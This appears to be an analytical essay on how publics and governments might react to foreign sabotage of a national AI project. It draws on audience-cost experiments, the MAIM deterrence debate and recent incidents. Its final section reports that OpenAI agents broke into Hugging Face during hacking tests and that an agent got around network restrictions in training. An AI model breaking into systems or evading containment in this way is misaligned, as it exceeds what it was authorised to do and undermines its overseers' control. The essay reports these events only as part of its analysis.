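No one can observe the blackout at Natanz in an Iran that had never boasted about its centrifuges, but researchers can make a similar comparison with written scenarios. In a scenario experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent one version of a crisis, and the versions differ in one detail. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of hawks and doves, or of the president's admirers and opponents, so any difference in their answers comes from the changed detail or from chance. If 350 people read each version, a gap of more than about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

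Changing one detail of the story can also affect what readers assume about details it omits. Someone who reads that a president made a threat may assume he expected it to work. If the threat fails and he doesn't carry it out, that reader may think less of him for misjudging the situation, without caring much about the broken promise.

### Threats that leaders do not carry out

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents judged either a president who had stayed out of a foreign conflict or one who had threatened to intervene and then stayed out anyway. The country does not fight in either case, so the difference in approval measures the effect of the empty threat. Tomz found that empty threats lowered approval under a wide range of conditions, and that the loss grew with the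 level of escalation. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* reports the same effect among 2,235 people in Britain, though its size varied.

A government that had not threatened anyone before a rival sabotaged its AI project resembles the president who stayed out in Tomz's experiment, so the result does not show how much public approval it would lose by showing restraint.

Tomz also did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval he loses by fighting. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) reports two large experiments on representative samples that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Leaders have to weigh both losses. If ignoring sabotage would lower a president's approval by ten points and a reprisal would lower it by fifteen, public anger at restraint gives him no reason to retaliate.

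Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people may also punish a leader for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. Part of the penalty Tomz measured may therefore be for making the threat rather than for backing down. One way to separate the two is to add a third group, whose president makes the threat and carries it out. If 60% approve of staying out, 52% of threatening and fighting, and 45% of threatening and backing down, Tomz's comparison gives an audience cost of 15 points. The president would have lost eight of those points even if he had kept his word, so only the other seven are a penalty for inconsistency.

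Those figures are invented, but Kertzer and Brutger's experiment led them to a similar conclusion. According to the summary published with their replication data, earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Related research finds that hawks worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about a reputation for belligerence. A president whose supporters are mostly doves might therefore lose little by ignoring sabotage, even of a project he had praised every week.

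*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that most of the lost approval is an "incompetence cost", meaning that people disapprove because the leader failed to get the outcome they wanted. The same researchers wrote on Duck of Minerva that existing research overestimates audience costs. They argue that the details earlier experiments varied in their scenarios also changed what respondents expected a policy to achieve.

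If perceived incompetence explains most of the penalty, retaliation may not help much after sabotage. A government that let foreign agents into its most celebrated laboratory looks incompetent whether or not it retaliates. Some voters may want a reprisal, but others will want to know who was in charge of security.

People also seem to forgive some kinds of inconsistency. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that a president lost support by backing out of a threat and, to a lesser extent, by entering a conflict after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, describes a repeat of their experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again supported the president less if he backed out, but not if he entered a conflict he had promised to avoid. A government that at first plays down an act of sabotage could then retaliate later without losing much support.

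### Why a boast might work like a threat

None of these scenarios includes a boast. A boast commits a leader to nothing, but there are two arguments that it could still make restraint more politically damaging.

The first concerns expectations. In *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, Acharya and Grillo model voters who judge an outcome against a reference point, roughly what they expected. A leader who challenges a rival may raise that reference point, so that backing down feels like a loss even if the country is no worse off. Boasting about a lead in AI could raise expectations in the same way. But the disappointment would then come mostly from the sabotage itself, since a reprisal would not restore a ruined training run. In the model, backing down can also benefit the leader, depending on the reference point, so expectations alone do not settle whether a boast makes restraint more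 politically damaging.

The second argument is about who pays attention. According to *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations*, only interest groups and an attentive minority follow an obscure issue. As the issue becomes more prominent, ordinary voters join the audience, and they tend to value national honor more highly and know less about the subject. Years of ceremonies and speeches might therefore change who judges the government without making anybody prouder. Specialists might see good reasons for restraint after a rival damaged an obscure laboratory, but voters who heard that the rival had damaged the national AI project would be less likely to see them.

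Survey experiments usually hide any effect a boast has by drawing attention to an issue, because they give every respondent the story and ask for an opinion. A boast that worked only this way would appear to have no effect in the experiment, although it might have a large one outside it.

### What an attack does to people's resolve

The experiment closest to the reactions expected after sabotage concerns military planes. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, ask why attacks such as Pearl Harbor seem to have made the attacked country's citizens less willing to give in, even though an attack leads a country to expect more harm if it resists. They call this effect provocation and explain it mainly by concern for reputation and honor, since giving way after an attack is more humiliating than giving way before one.

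In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All of them read about a tense dispute over the right of American forces to operate in the East China Sea. The computer then assigned each person to one of five versions:

- A control group read nothing more.
- In the attack version, China intentionally shot down an American plane, and the pilot died.
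- In the collision version, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and hit the American plane on the third, killing the pilot.
- In the near-miss version, the Chinese plane made the same passes and almost hit it.
- In the accident version, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine flight.

The shooting made people more willing to stand firm on all four of the researchers' measures.

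| Share of respondents willing to | Control group | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

Most of this new resolve was moderate. The share who would stand firm whatever the risk of war only rose from 3% to 6%.

People may also want to stand firm after an attack because it makes China seem more aggressive than they had thought, rather than because of honor. Respondents who read about the shooting judged China's intentions to be more aggressive. Comparing the collision with the near miss was meant to rule out this explanation, because the Chinese pilot behaves identically in both and only luck determines whether anyone dies. Respondents in these two groups judged China's intentions and military strength about equally, but 58%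 of those who read about the collision supported using force, compared with 46% of those who read about the near miss.

The accident version, which tested whether people simply hate to waste a sacrifice, had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. A pilot's death increased Americans' resolve only when a rival was involved in it. This supports a distinction between accidents and hostile acts that the shuttle polls could not test. If it holds, a government that passed off sabotage as a malfunction would avoid the demand for a tough response, not just postpone it.

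The results are less helpful on sabotage that kills nobody, because an American died in every version in which the Chinese did damage. In the only hostile version without a death, the near miss, support for force was six points higher than in the control group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. No version had China destroy something expensive without hurting anyone, as a saboteur of an AI project presumably would.

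Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang's survey of past crises points the same way. They describe deaths as central to provocation and quote the French general Ferdinand Foch, who was asked in 1910 what the smallest useful British force would be. He answered that he wanted one soldier, and promised to make sure the man was killed. From such cases they infer that incidents provoke more when they are fatal, insulting, public and intentional, and when nobody apologizes. Sabotage is intentional, but the saboteur normally keeps it private and tries not to insult the target. As an exception, they cite the American warship *Maine*, whose sinking in 1898 outraged Americans even though nobody knew whether Spain had attacked it.

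The researchers also asked respondents what had mattered most in their decision. Avoiding a war that could cost many lives came first, and punishing China came well behind the other considerations. The attack and the collision made punishing China and honoring the dead pilot much more important to respondents and made the risk of war less important. Their effect on concern for America's reputation was only suggestive. If honoring the pilot mattered more than the country's reputation, the theory of honor describes something closer to loyalty between compatriots than to pride in an achievement.

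The researchers also varied whether the United States was militarily stronger or weaker than China, but this made little difference. The effects of the attack were six to ten times larger. Leaders in Tehran could not be so indifferent to the balance of forces, so public resolve of this kind may be better evidence of the pressure on a government than of its choice.

Most importantly, respondents said what the United States should do, not how they would rate a president who did less. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang think it plausible that leaders would lose support at home for backing down after an attack, but they cannot confirm this with their data. In Iran, many people who called their government's restraint a mistake still liked their president.

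### When the attacker denies it

A saboteur normally denies responsibility or says nothing. Three experiments with American respondents in 2022 and 2023 tested whether a denial works even when people have good reason to disbelieve it. Respondents read that warships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Half then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and the other half read that it had denied involvement.

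Among the 954 people in the first experiment, the denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for an airstrike and for war each fell by about a fifth. A second experiment, with 477 people, replaced Iran with Qatar, which Americans distrust less, and the effect was about 50% larger. In the third, 492 people read evidence from crew members, satellite pictures, foreign intelligence services and reporters that Iran was responsible. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its size in the first experiment and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

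Not all of these experiments had the same result. Pischedda and Cheon asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base, with Russia either claiming or denying responsibility for it. Support for an airstrike or a war did not differ significantly between the two versions.

The tanker experiments also measured something close to wounded pride. Psychologists distinguish humiliation from shame because a humiliated person blames somebody else for the loss of status. Respondents rated how insulted they felt as American citizens, how sure they were that the accused country was guilty, and how much America's reputation would suffer if it did nothing. In the first experiment, doubt about guilt accounted for 32% of the fall in support for escalation, lower concern for reputation for 22%, and a weaker sense of insult for only 10%. In the third, the denial did not clearly change how insulted people felt.

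The percentages are less reliable than the overall effects because the experiment randomized who read the denial but not who felt insulted. People who felt insulted may have differed from the others in ways that also made them want escalation. The denial did not work consistently better or worse on people who strongly believed in their nation's superiority, which is mild evidence against the idea that the proudest citizens are the hardest to calm.

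A government that wants to hold back after sabotage could use the attacker's denial. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found that support for retaliation depends heavily on how certain the attacked government says it is about who was responsible. Officials who publish intercepted messages and satellite photographs make restraint harder for themselves than officials who say that investigations are continuing. For seven weeks after the fire at Natanz, Iran's government said it was still investigating.

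### What leaders can say to lower the price

The best experiments on official rhetoric come from China, where a government without competitive elections still worries about nationalist anger. Much of this research suggests that denouncing a foreign offense is risky. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical, face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. They tested this with two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which relies on a comparison created by real events rather than random assignment.

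This qualifies the idea that an attack produces a rally effect leaders can use to justify restraint. It also gives governments that plan to hold back a reason not to dwell on old attacks. A state that commemorates each act of sabotage with speeches and tributes to martyrs would face more public disapproval the next time it responded quietly.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two scenario experiments in China, one on an invented crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Chinese respondents disapproved of inaction more when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, much as Tomz's American respondents did. But vague tough talk raised approval even though no action followed, as did statements that justified present restraint by promising future success.

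Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston gave Chinese respondents different justifications for backing down in a crisis over disputed islands, including China's identity as a peaceful nation and the damage a war would do to its economy. Several of these justifications reduced opposition to the decision. American evidence is similar. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that leaders can reduce public disapproval by explaining why they backed down.

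Leaders might find it especially easy to turn a boast into such a justification. A president who has spent years praising the nation's AI project could say that the country will lead the field in ten years despite its rivals' sabotage, and that retaliating would be a distraction. That resembles the promise of future success that Chinese respondents liked, and it depends on the same pride that is supposed to make restraint politically difficult.

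These experiments probably exaggerate how well such explanations work, because nobody in the scenario challenges the leader. In a real crisis, an opposition politician would call the same statement an excuse, and some voters would hear that criticism before the statement itself. The Chinese state can limit such criticism, so the experiments may be fairly accurate for China but overestimate how well explanations work in the United States. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize their government in a survey, although that caution would affect every version of the scenario.

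### What the scenarios leave out

Most of the scenarios above involve military forces or disputes over sea and territory. A government that backs down over an island gives up the island or weakens its claim to it, while one that ignores the sabotage of an AI project concedes nothing, though its restraint may invite more attacks. The penalty for ignoring sabotage is therefore probably smaller than the penalties found in territorial disputes. But sabotage happens inside the country's borders, and an attack on American soil might anger people more than a plane lost over a distant sea.

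Respondents also risk nothing by choosing war in a questionnaire, so surveys may overstate support for it. Iranians were somewhat more in favor of expanding their nuclear program when CISSM asked about a hypothetical American attack than after a real one. Surveys could also understate the public's reaction, because people reading about an imaginary pilot don't see his photograph, his parents or a week of television coverage. Nobody has shown which error is larger for sabotage.

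Respondents also answer a minute or two after reading, when they are thinking mainly about the crisis. Voters judge a president on prices and jobs as well, and Eisenhower's ratings suggest that even a famous setback can matter little beside other concerns. A ten-point drop in an experiment might therefore be only one or two points in a real poll, and disappear by the next election. But the experiments also miss losses other than lower approval, such as President Rouhani's loss of control over enrichment policy in 2020.

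### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied how a government presents a technology program and then told respondents that a foreign state had sabotaged it. Such an experiment would be inexpensive for research on war, and most of its design could come from existing studies.

Every respondent would read about the same government-backed AI project, with the same budget, purpose and results. In the pride version, the president would call it proof of what the nation can do and open the data center with flags and an anthem. The plain version would instead describe the building and its contractors at equal length. Both versions would say that the project is important for defense and industry. Otherwise, the pride version might also make the project seem more valuable, and the researchers could not tell whether pride or perceived value had affected people's reactions. Before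 the story continues, the researchers would ask respondents how proud they are of the project and, separately, how important they think it is.

The computer would then assign one of four endings, which makes eight groups.

| Ending | What the gap between the pride and plain versions measures |
|---|---|
| A large training run fails, and officials blame a technical fault | The cost of an apparent failure (f) |
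| Reporters reveal that a rival sabotaged the run and that the government hid it and did nothing | The extra penalty for exposed inaction (b) |
| The government announces the sabotage and retaliates | The humiliation of admitting the attack (c) |
| The government announces the sabotage promptly and does not retaliate | Whether prompt honesty softens the penalty for inaction |

In the illustrative model, more pride favors openness once p, the chance of exposure, exceeds (c − f)/(b − f). Suppose that approval of the president is lower in the pride version than in the plain one by 10 points after exposed inaction (b), 4 points after an open response (c) and 2 points after an apparent fault (f). The threshold is then (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. The researchers would not need to know how much pride the flags and the anthem had added, because the amount cancels out. If the open response produced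 a rally, approval after it might be higher in the pride version, and the threshold would fall further.

The fourth ending would help separate anger at inaction from anger at the cover-up. If the pride version lowers approval by 10 points when the government hides the attack but by 3 when it admits the attack, most of the penalty is for the secrecy.

Approval of the president would be the main outcome. Respondents should also choose among responses ranging from no action to sanctions, a secret cyberattack and open strikes. Half of them should first read a sentence about the risk of war, since support can drop sharply when a question mentions drawbacks. Another question should ask whom people blame, because someone who blames the project's security staff may want resignations rather than a reprisal. To test whether respondents act on their opinions, the researchers could offer to send a message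 to each respondent's representative in Congress and count how many accept. They could interview the same people again two weeks later to see how much of the anger remains.

The test needs many more people than most experiments of this kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. To detect that one gap is 10 points larger than another, they need about 780 per group, or more than 6,000 across all eight groups. With groups of about 350, as in the experiment on the planes, they could reliably detect a difference between the gaps only if it were about 15 points or more. If the true difference is five points, they would need about 25,000 people in total, and a small study that found no difference would be weak evidence that pride has no effect.

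American respondents, including those who read the plain version, have already heard their president boast about AI, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of boasting. The flags and the anthem may also make Democrats dislike the project more. Using an unfamiliar technology, such as a fusion reactor, and a president without a name or party would reduce both problems, but the results would be less informative about AI.

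A separate sample could include people who might one day advise on such a decision. Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts* describes an experiment on attackers who hide behind cyber operations or proxy groups, for which Hedgecock and Sukin have already recruited 735 American military cadets. If officials or officers reacted more strongly to the pride version than the public did, that would support Mercer's suspicion that leaders mistake their own pride for the nation's.

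## Frontier AI as a national project

Some strategists expect, or even recommend, something close to a scenario in which a rival corrupts a celebrated AI project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

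### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The proposal concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state might build weapons that could overwhelm even nuclear-armed rivals, who could not trust it to hold back. They would rather sabotage the project first, by secretly degrading training runs, hacking data centers or, in an extreme case, bombing them. If every state expects this, none should risk an outright bid for dominance.

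Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the first critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They would tie the threats mainly to an "intelligence recursion", in which fleets of AIs design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. They consider today's projects easy targets because the data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attacker, so the victim has to know who attacked. Sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival finished its project, so they conclude that it can deter even if no one can trace it.

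Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable and argues that AI clearly meets none of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is hard to say which step would justify an attack. A saboteur also risks retaliation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. For example, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.

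Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raise a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that halts its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might carry on and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend research money on protection. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines, noting that no state has taken down the American power grid, though Washington has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

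The critics argue persuasively that MAIM would be less stable than the nuclear standoff. But Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a state can stop a project without anyone proving who did it, and this matters more for whether governments stay silent. Their scheme includes an escalation ladder, in which a state uses minor sabotage to warn a rival before doing anything worse. The warning works only if the rival's government recognizes it, but the rival's public need not know, and the government might prefer that it didn't. This resembles the tacit cooperation Carson found between the American and Soviet governments during the Korean War.

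An attacked government may not recognize the warning either. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon notes that cyberattacks leave armed forces unsure whether a failure is an enemy's work or their own fault. A spoiled training run would raise the same doubt, and the government might blame its own engineers and miss the warning.

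### What the strategists say about the target's public

Neither side of the debate examines how citizens would react after learning that a foreign state had damaged their country's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage "domestically", meaning to the saboteur's own public. Wildeford and Delaney come closer in a short paragraph about the United States. They write that negotiating under a Chinese threat could look weak and that opponents could portray it as giving in to blackmail, while anti-war feeling might increase support for negotiating. But they are discussing public reactions to giving in to a threat, before any sabotage takes place.

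Their point strengthens the RAND objection. If a president halts a training run because China has threatened it, his opponents can say he chose to surrender. If he continues and a saboteur ruins the run, they can accuse him of guarding it badly, but only if they find out. Halting and being sabotaged may harm the country about equally, but halting could be worse for the president. Pride in the project would widen the difference, making the threat of sabotage less likely to deter him. Similarly, the Iranians who treated their nuclear program as sacred became less willing to accept a deal when refusing it carried a penalty.

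Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection lists ways to deter attacks on AI development. One is to make threats of retaliation believable through public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon. National pride could strengthen such commitments. A president who has called the national AI project the country's greatest achievement, and has promised to avenge any attack on it, would find it hard to do nothing. But the promise puts no pressure on him if the public never learns of the attack. It might therefore encourage rivals to use deniable methods, which Mueller considers very difficult to deter by threatening punishment. He adds that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage.

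Retaliation in kind might not satisfy anyone. Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player trading a rook for the opponent's queen, because a state losing the race may gladly let its own AI sector be damaged if it can cripple the leader's. To punish such a state, a government would have to threaten something else the state valued, with a greater risk of escalation.

Where a government puts its data centers could affect how angry the public becomes if they are attacked. AI Frontiers reports that the MAIM proposal favors rural sites that a rival could hit without killing civilians. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing likely targets near civilians to make escalation seem more likely. The evidence from Iran and from the experiment on military planes suggests that deaths provoke people far more than damaged machines do. Remote data centers would therefore make it easier for a government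 to hold back after an attack, which would also make attacking less risky.

Pride could also lead states to misread a rival's reaction to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival responds to early sabotage by hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, other states will have ample proof of its belligerence. But a government might rebuild on a larger scale to satisfy a proud public without retaliating. Iran, for example, promised a larger building after the fire at Natanz. Foreign analysts might mistake a gesture meant for voters for a bid for dominance, and their governments might sabotage the project again.

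A government that boasts about its AI might invite the first attack on it. AI Frontiers warns that a state may spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is, but a government that presents its AI as a national triumph has an incentive to exaggerate. Its citizens may discount the exaggeration, while a rival's intelligence service may take it seriously for fear of missing a real breakthrough. Presenting the project as a source of pride could also make sabotage harder to ignore.

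Two of the three RAND critiques would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favors resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Resilience would also help at home, because a government that could restore a corrupted model from a clean copy within days could admit the attack with little embarrassment and perhaps even boast of the recovery.

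### How governments present AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, presents AI as a race for "global dominance" and says that America and its allies must win it as they won the space race. In November 2025 an executive order created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI, and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

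Kennedy wanted the world to watch Apollo, and a failure would have been public. The Manhattan Project was secret, so sabotage could have stayed secret too, and Americans could not take pride in it until it had produced a bomb. Frontier AI combines Apollo's publicity with some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Its developers advertise their models, but outsiders see little of how a training run is going.

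Official American language also emphasizes being ahead of other countries more than achieving something. A claim to dominance, such as Trump's boast in September 2026 about the lead over China, is easier to undermine than a claim of achievement, because a rival's success can refute it even if American AI works perfectly. In Smith and Kim's terms, such a claim appeals more to a sense of national superiority than to pride in particular achievements.

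China's government embraced DeepSeek after the company had succeeded. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. In February President Xi Jinping invited him and other entrepreneurs to a symposium in Beijing. The next month Foreign Minister Wang Yi placed DeepSeek in a line of Chinese achievements starting with the country's first nuclear bombs and satellite, and said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough".

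That sentence could help a government restrain public anger after sabotage. It presents foreign obstruction as making China stronger, which implies that the proper answer to an attack is another breakthrough. Beijing had also promised nothing about DeepSeek in advance, so it could praise a private company's success and would have less to explain if the company later had a setback. An American president who has promised to stay in first place would have more to explain.

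The United Arab Emirates has promoted AI as a national ambition since at least 2017, when it appointed the world's first minister for AI. A state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi later named its language models Falcon, after the national bird. But about nine in ten residents are foreigners, and much of the country's AI effort seems intended to impress investors and other governments, so it is at least as much about prestige as national pride.

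### Whether citizens share the pride

In RAND's spring 2025 survey, the best-known American poll on AI leadership, respondents rated the importance of American leadership from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). The survey had no question about pride, and someone could choose 10 without feeling any, for example because she feared Chinese weapons or expected AI to create jobs. Men gave higher ratings than women, ratings tended to rise with age, and people with at most a high school diploma gave lower ratings.

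For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. They measured support for six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous killing. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers suggest may reflect a sense of strategic necessity. If so, some people support military AI out of fear, and an attack on their own country's AI might frighten them further.

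| Survey | What respondents judged | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership to the national interest | Usefulness |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Concern if China became the leader | Fear of a rival |
| Issues & Insights and TIPP, January 2025 | Concern that China will surpass the United States, and support for more investment | Fear of a rival and support for spending |
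| Jones, since 2024 | Further development of AI | Approval of the technology |
| Jungherr and colleagues, January 2026 | Six military uses of AI | Approval of military use |
| Huang and colleagues, February–April 2025 | How reliable and understanding DeepSeek and ChatGPT are | Trust |

None of these items measures pride, so the claim that official boasting has made Americans proud of their AI has no direct support. A pollster could easily adapt Smith and Kim's question about scientific and technological achievements to measure pride in AI.

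The indirect evidence is not encouraging, given the falling support in Jones's survey and the local opposition to data centers. Wanting the country to lead in a technology one distrusts seems closer to how people feel about weapons than to the affection Americans felt for NASA. After sabotage, a public with this attitude might well demand better protection before it demanded redress for a national insult.

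*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) comes closest to measuring emotional attachment. The survey covered 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic and a foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that the system works well. Affective trust is closer to a personal bond, and was measured with questions such as whether respondents would share their emotional state with the system and whether they trusted it to understand their needs.

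DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and clearly higher on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18). The gap in affective trust was wider among people who had more trust in their government, including its handling of AI. DeepSeek led by 0.09 points among people whose trust in government was one standard deviation below average, and by 0.43 points among those one standard deviation above. DeepSeek's better command of Chinese might explain why people felt closer to it overall, but it would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider among people who trusted the government more.

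Huang and colleagues suggest that the result arises partly because trusting citizens see a domestic model as "a symbolic extension of national identity". This idea is part of their theory, but none of the example questions they print mentions China, the nation or pride. The sample is also weak evidence about ordinary citizens. Judging by the averages published for students and others, about two-thirds of respondents were students, whose mean age was 19. All respondents had used a foreign model, which in China often means getting around official restrictions. The online survey began only weeks after DeepSeek became world news, when enthusiasm for it was probably near its height.

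If the pattern holds more widely, the people most attached to a national AI model are also those who most trust the government. That could make restraint easier, because the citizens most upset by sabotage would also be the most likely to believe officials who asked for patience. Iran's experience suggests that governments should not rely on this. The Islamic Republic's firmest supporters were also among the most critical of compromise with the United States, and the government needed their support.

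### The attack on DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, the day American technology shares fell, DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Existing users could still log in. Chinese state media quoted researchers at QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, who said the attacks came from IP addresses in the United States.

That was weak evidence against the American government. An internet address shows where a machine is, but the person controlling it may be on another continent. The same company's researchers later identified two botnets, networks of hijacked devices that their operators rent out, so almost anyone could have ordered the attack. DeepSeek's servers were also under exceptional strain from millions of new users, which gave the company a reason to blame an attack rather than overload, though both may have contributed.

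No Chinese ministry seems to have formally accused Washington in DeepSeek's case, though China does make such accusations when it wants to. In April 2025, Harbin police named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency and offered a reward for help in catching them over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. With DeepSeek, state media could point to the United States and give nationalists someone to blame, without the government making an accusation it would later have to act on.

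Officials may have had little to respond to. The attack did no known lasting damage, and it came two days before the Lunar New Year, when most offices close. DeepSeek was also at the peak of its success, so being attacked could look like a compliment. The attackers interfered with a public chatbot service, and there was no sign that they had touched a training run. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how Chinese people would react if a foreign intelligence service ruined the company's next model.

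Two days after the attack, the American security company Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. If the Chinese public had learned of serious sabotage, it might have asked whose security lapse had allowed it, as Iranians did after the blackout at Natanz. But DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund's founder, not the state, so the government could have left the company to answer.

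### The strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iran admitted to targeting the company. This was a better test than the attack on DeepSeek in that the damage was real and nobody doubted who had caused it.

The strikes on the data centers are a worse test of pride because the buildings belonged to an American company and provided ordinary computing services to banks, shops and other customers. An Emirati might be proud of Falcon or of the country's AI ministry, but few people take pride in rented servers. The strikes also came during a war in which Iran was firing at several countries, so any anger at the damage is impossible to separate from fear for family and home. This problem is greater for an Iranian data center reportedly hit in the same war, because Iranians had just lost their Supreme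 Leader and were living under bombardment.

No frontier training run is known to have been under way at the Amazon sites. Interrupted payments annoy customers for days, and engineers can move the work to another region. Losing a national model after a year of official promises would be different. Stargate UAE, the AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 and OpenAI announced in 2025, would be a closer equivalent to Natanz because leaders had presented it as proof that the country belonged among the AI powers.

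The strikes suggest that a country like the Emirates might lose more prestige abroad than among its own citizens. The Emirates had attracted foreign technology companies by being safe as well as rich, and drones hitting a data center weakened that reputation. A government concerned with prestige has reason to play down such damage, but in this case Amazon had to explain the outages to its customers.

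### OpenAI's pauses

The largest interruptions to American AI development so far have come from the developers themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI halted other training and much of the testing and use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

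Most of the argument over the break-in and the delay was about danger and regulation. If Americans had been as attached to OpenAI's models as they were to the space shuttle, politicians might have mourned the delay and promised to overcome it. Trump did something like this when he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", much as Reagan had promised more flights after *Challenger*. But Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the break-in, and OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national safety rules. At the end of September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

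These were the reactions of officials and companies, and they may not reflect public opinion, just as Washington's alarm after Sputnik did not. The pauses also differ from a shuttle accident in ways that would have limited any injury to national pride. Nobody died, and the company chose to stop, saying its systems were doing things it had not authorized. A citizen could take that explanation as evidence of how powerful American AI had become.

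A developer that has halted its training for safety reasons several times could halt it again after sabotage and give the same explanation, which the public would have no obvious reason to doubt. A rival would probably see the pause and might guess the cause, so the deception would work mainly at home. That would give an attacked government a way to stay quiet that Iran never had at Natanz, as long as nobody inside the company contradicted the explanation.
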